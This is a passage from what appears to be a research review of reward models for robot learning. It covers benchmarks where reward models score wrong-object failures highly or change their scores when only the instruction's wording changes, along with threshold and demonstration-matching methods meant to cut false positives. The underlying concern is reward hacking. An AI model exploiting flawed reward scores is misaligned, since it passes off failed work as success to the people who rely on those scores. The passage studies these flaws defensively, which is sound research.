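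Other 2026 work suggests the underlying scoring errors are not unusual. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including cases with a wrong destination. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter them, but step-by-step scores followed the usual course of an attempt more closely than the actual state of the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that a reward model can give the same recorded behaviour contradictory scores when only the instruction's wording changes. Neither result shows what a policy would learn from these errors.

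Some methods are designed to limit false positives. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if Robometer's probability is above 0.85. *RARM* (2026) compares an attempt with one successful demonstration and rewards only progress that it can match confidently. A stricter threshold helps when false positives score lower than real successes, but it would not have been enough on the drawer task from the second starting policy, where wrong-object failures had most of the highest scores.

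*CriticHack* recommends adding training examples that show the right action on another object in the same scene. RoboReward used altered instructions and Robometer used videos of other tasks to teach the models to follow the instruction, but neither method was enough to make them distinguish the drawers. The preprint does not retrain either model on the recommended examples, so it is untested whether they would fix the problem without a simulator.
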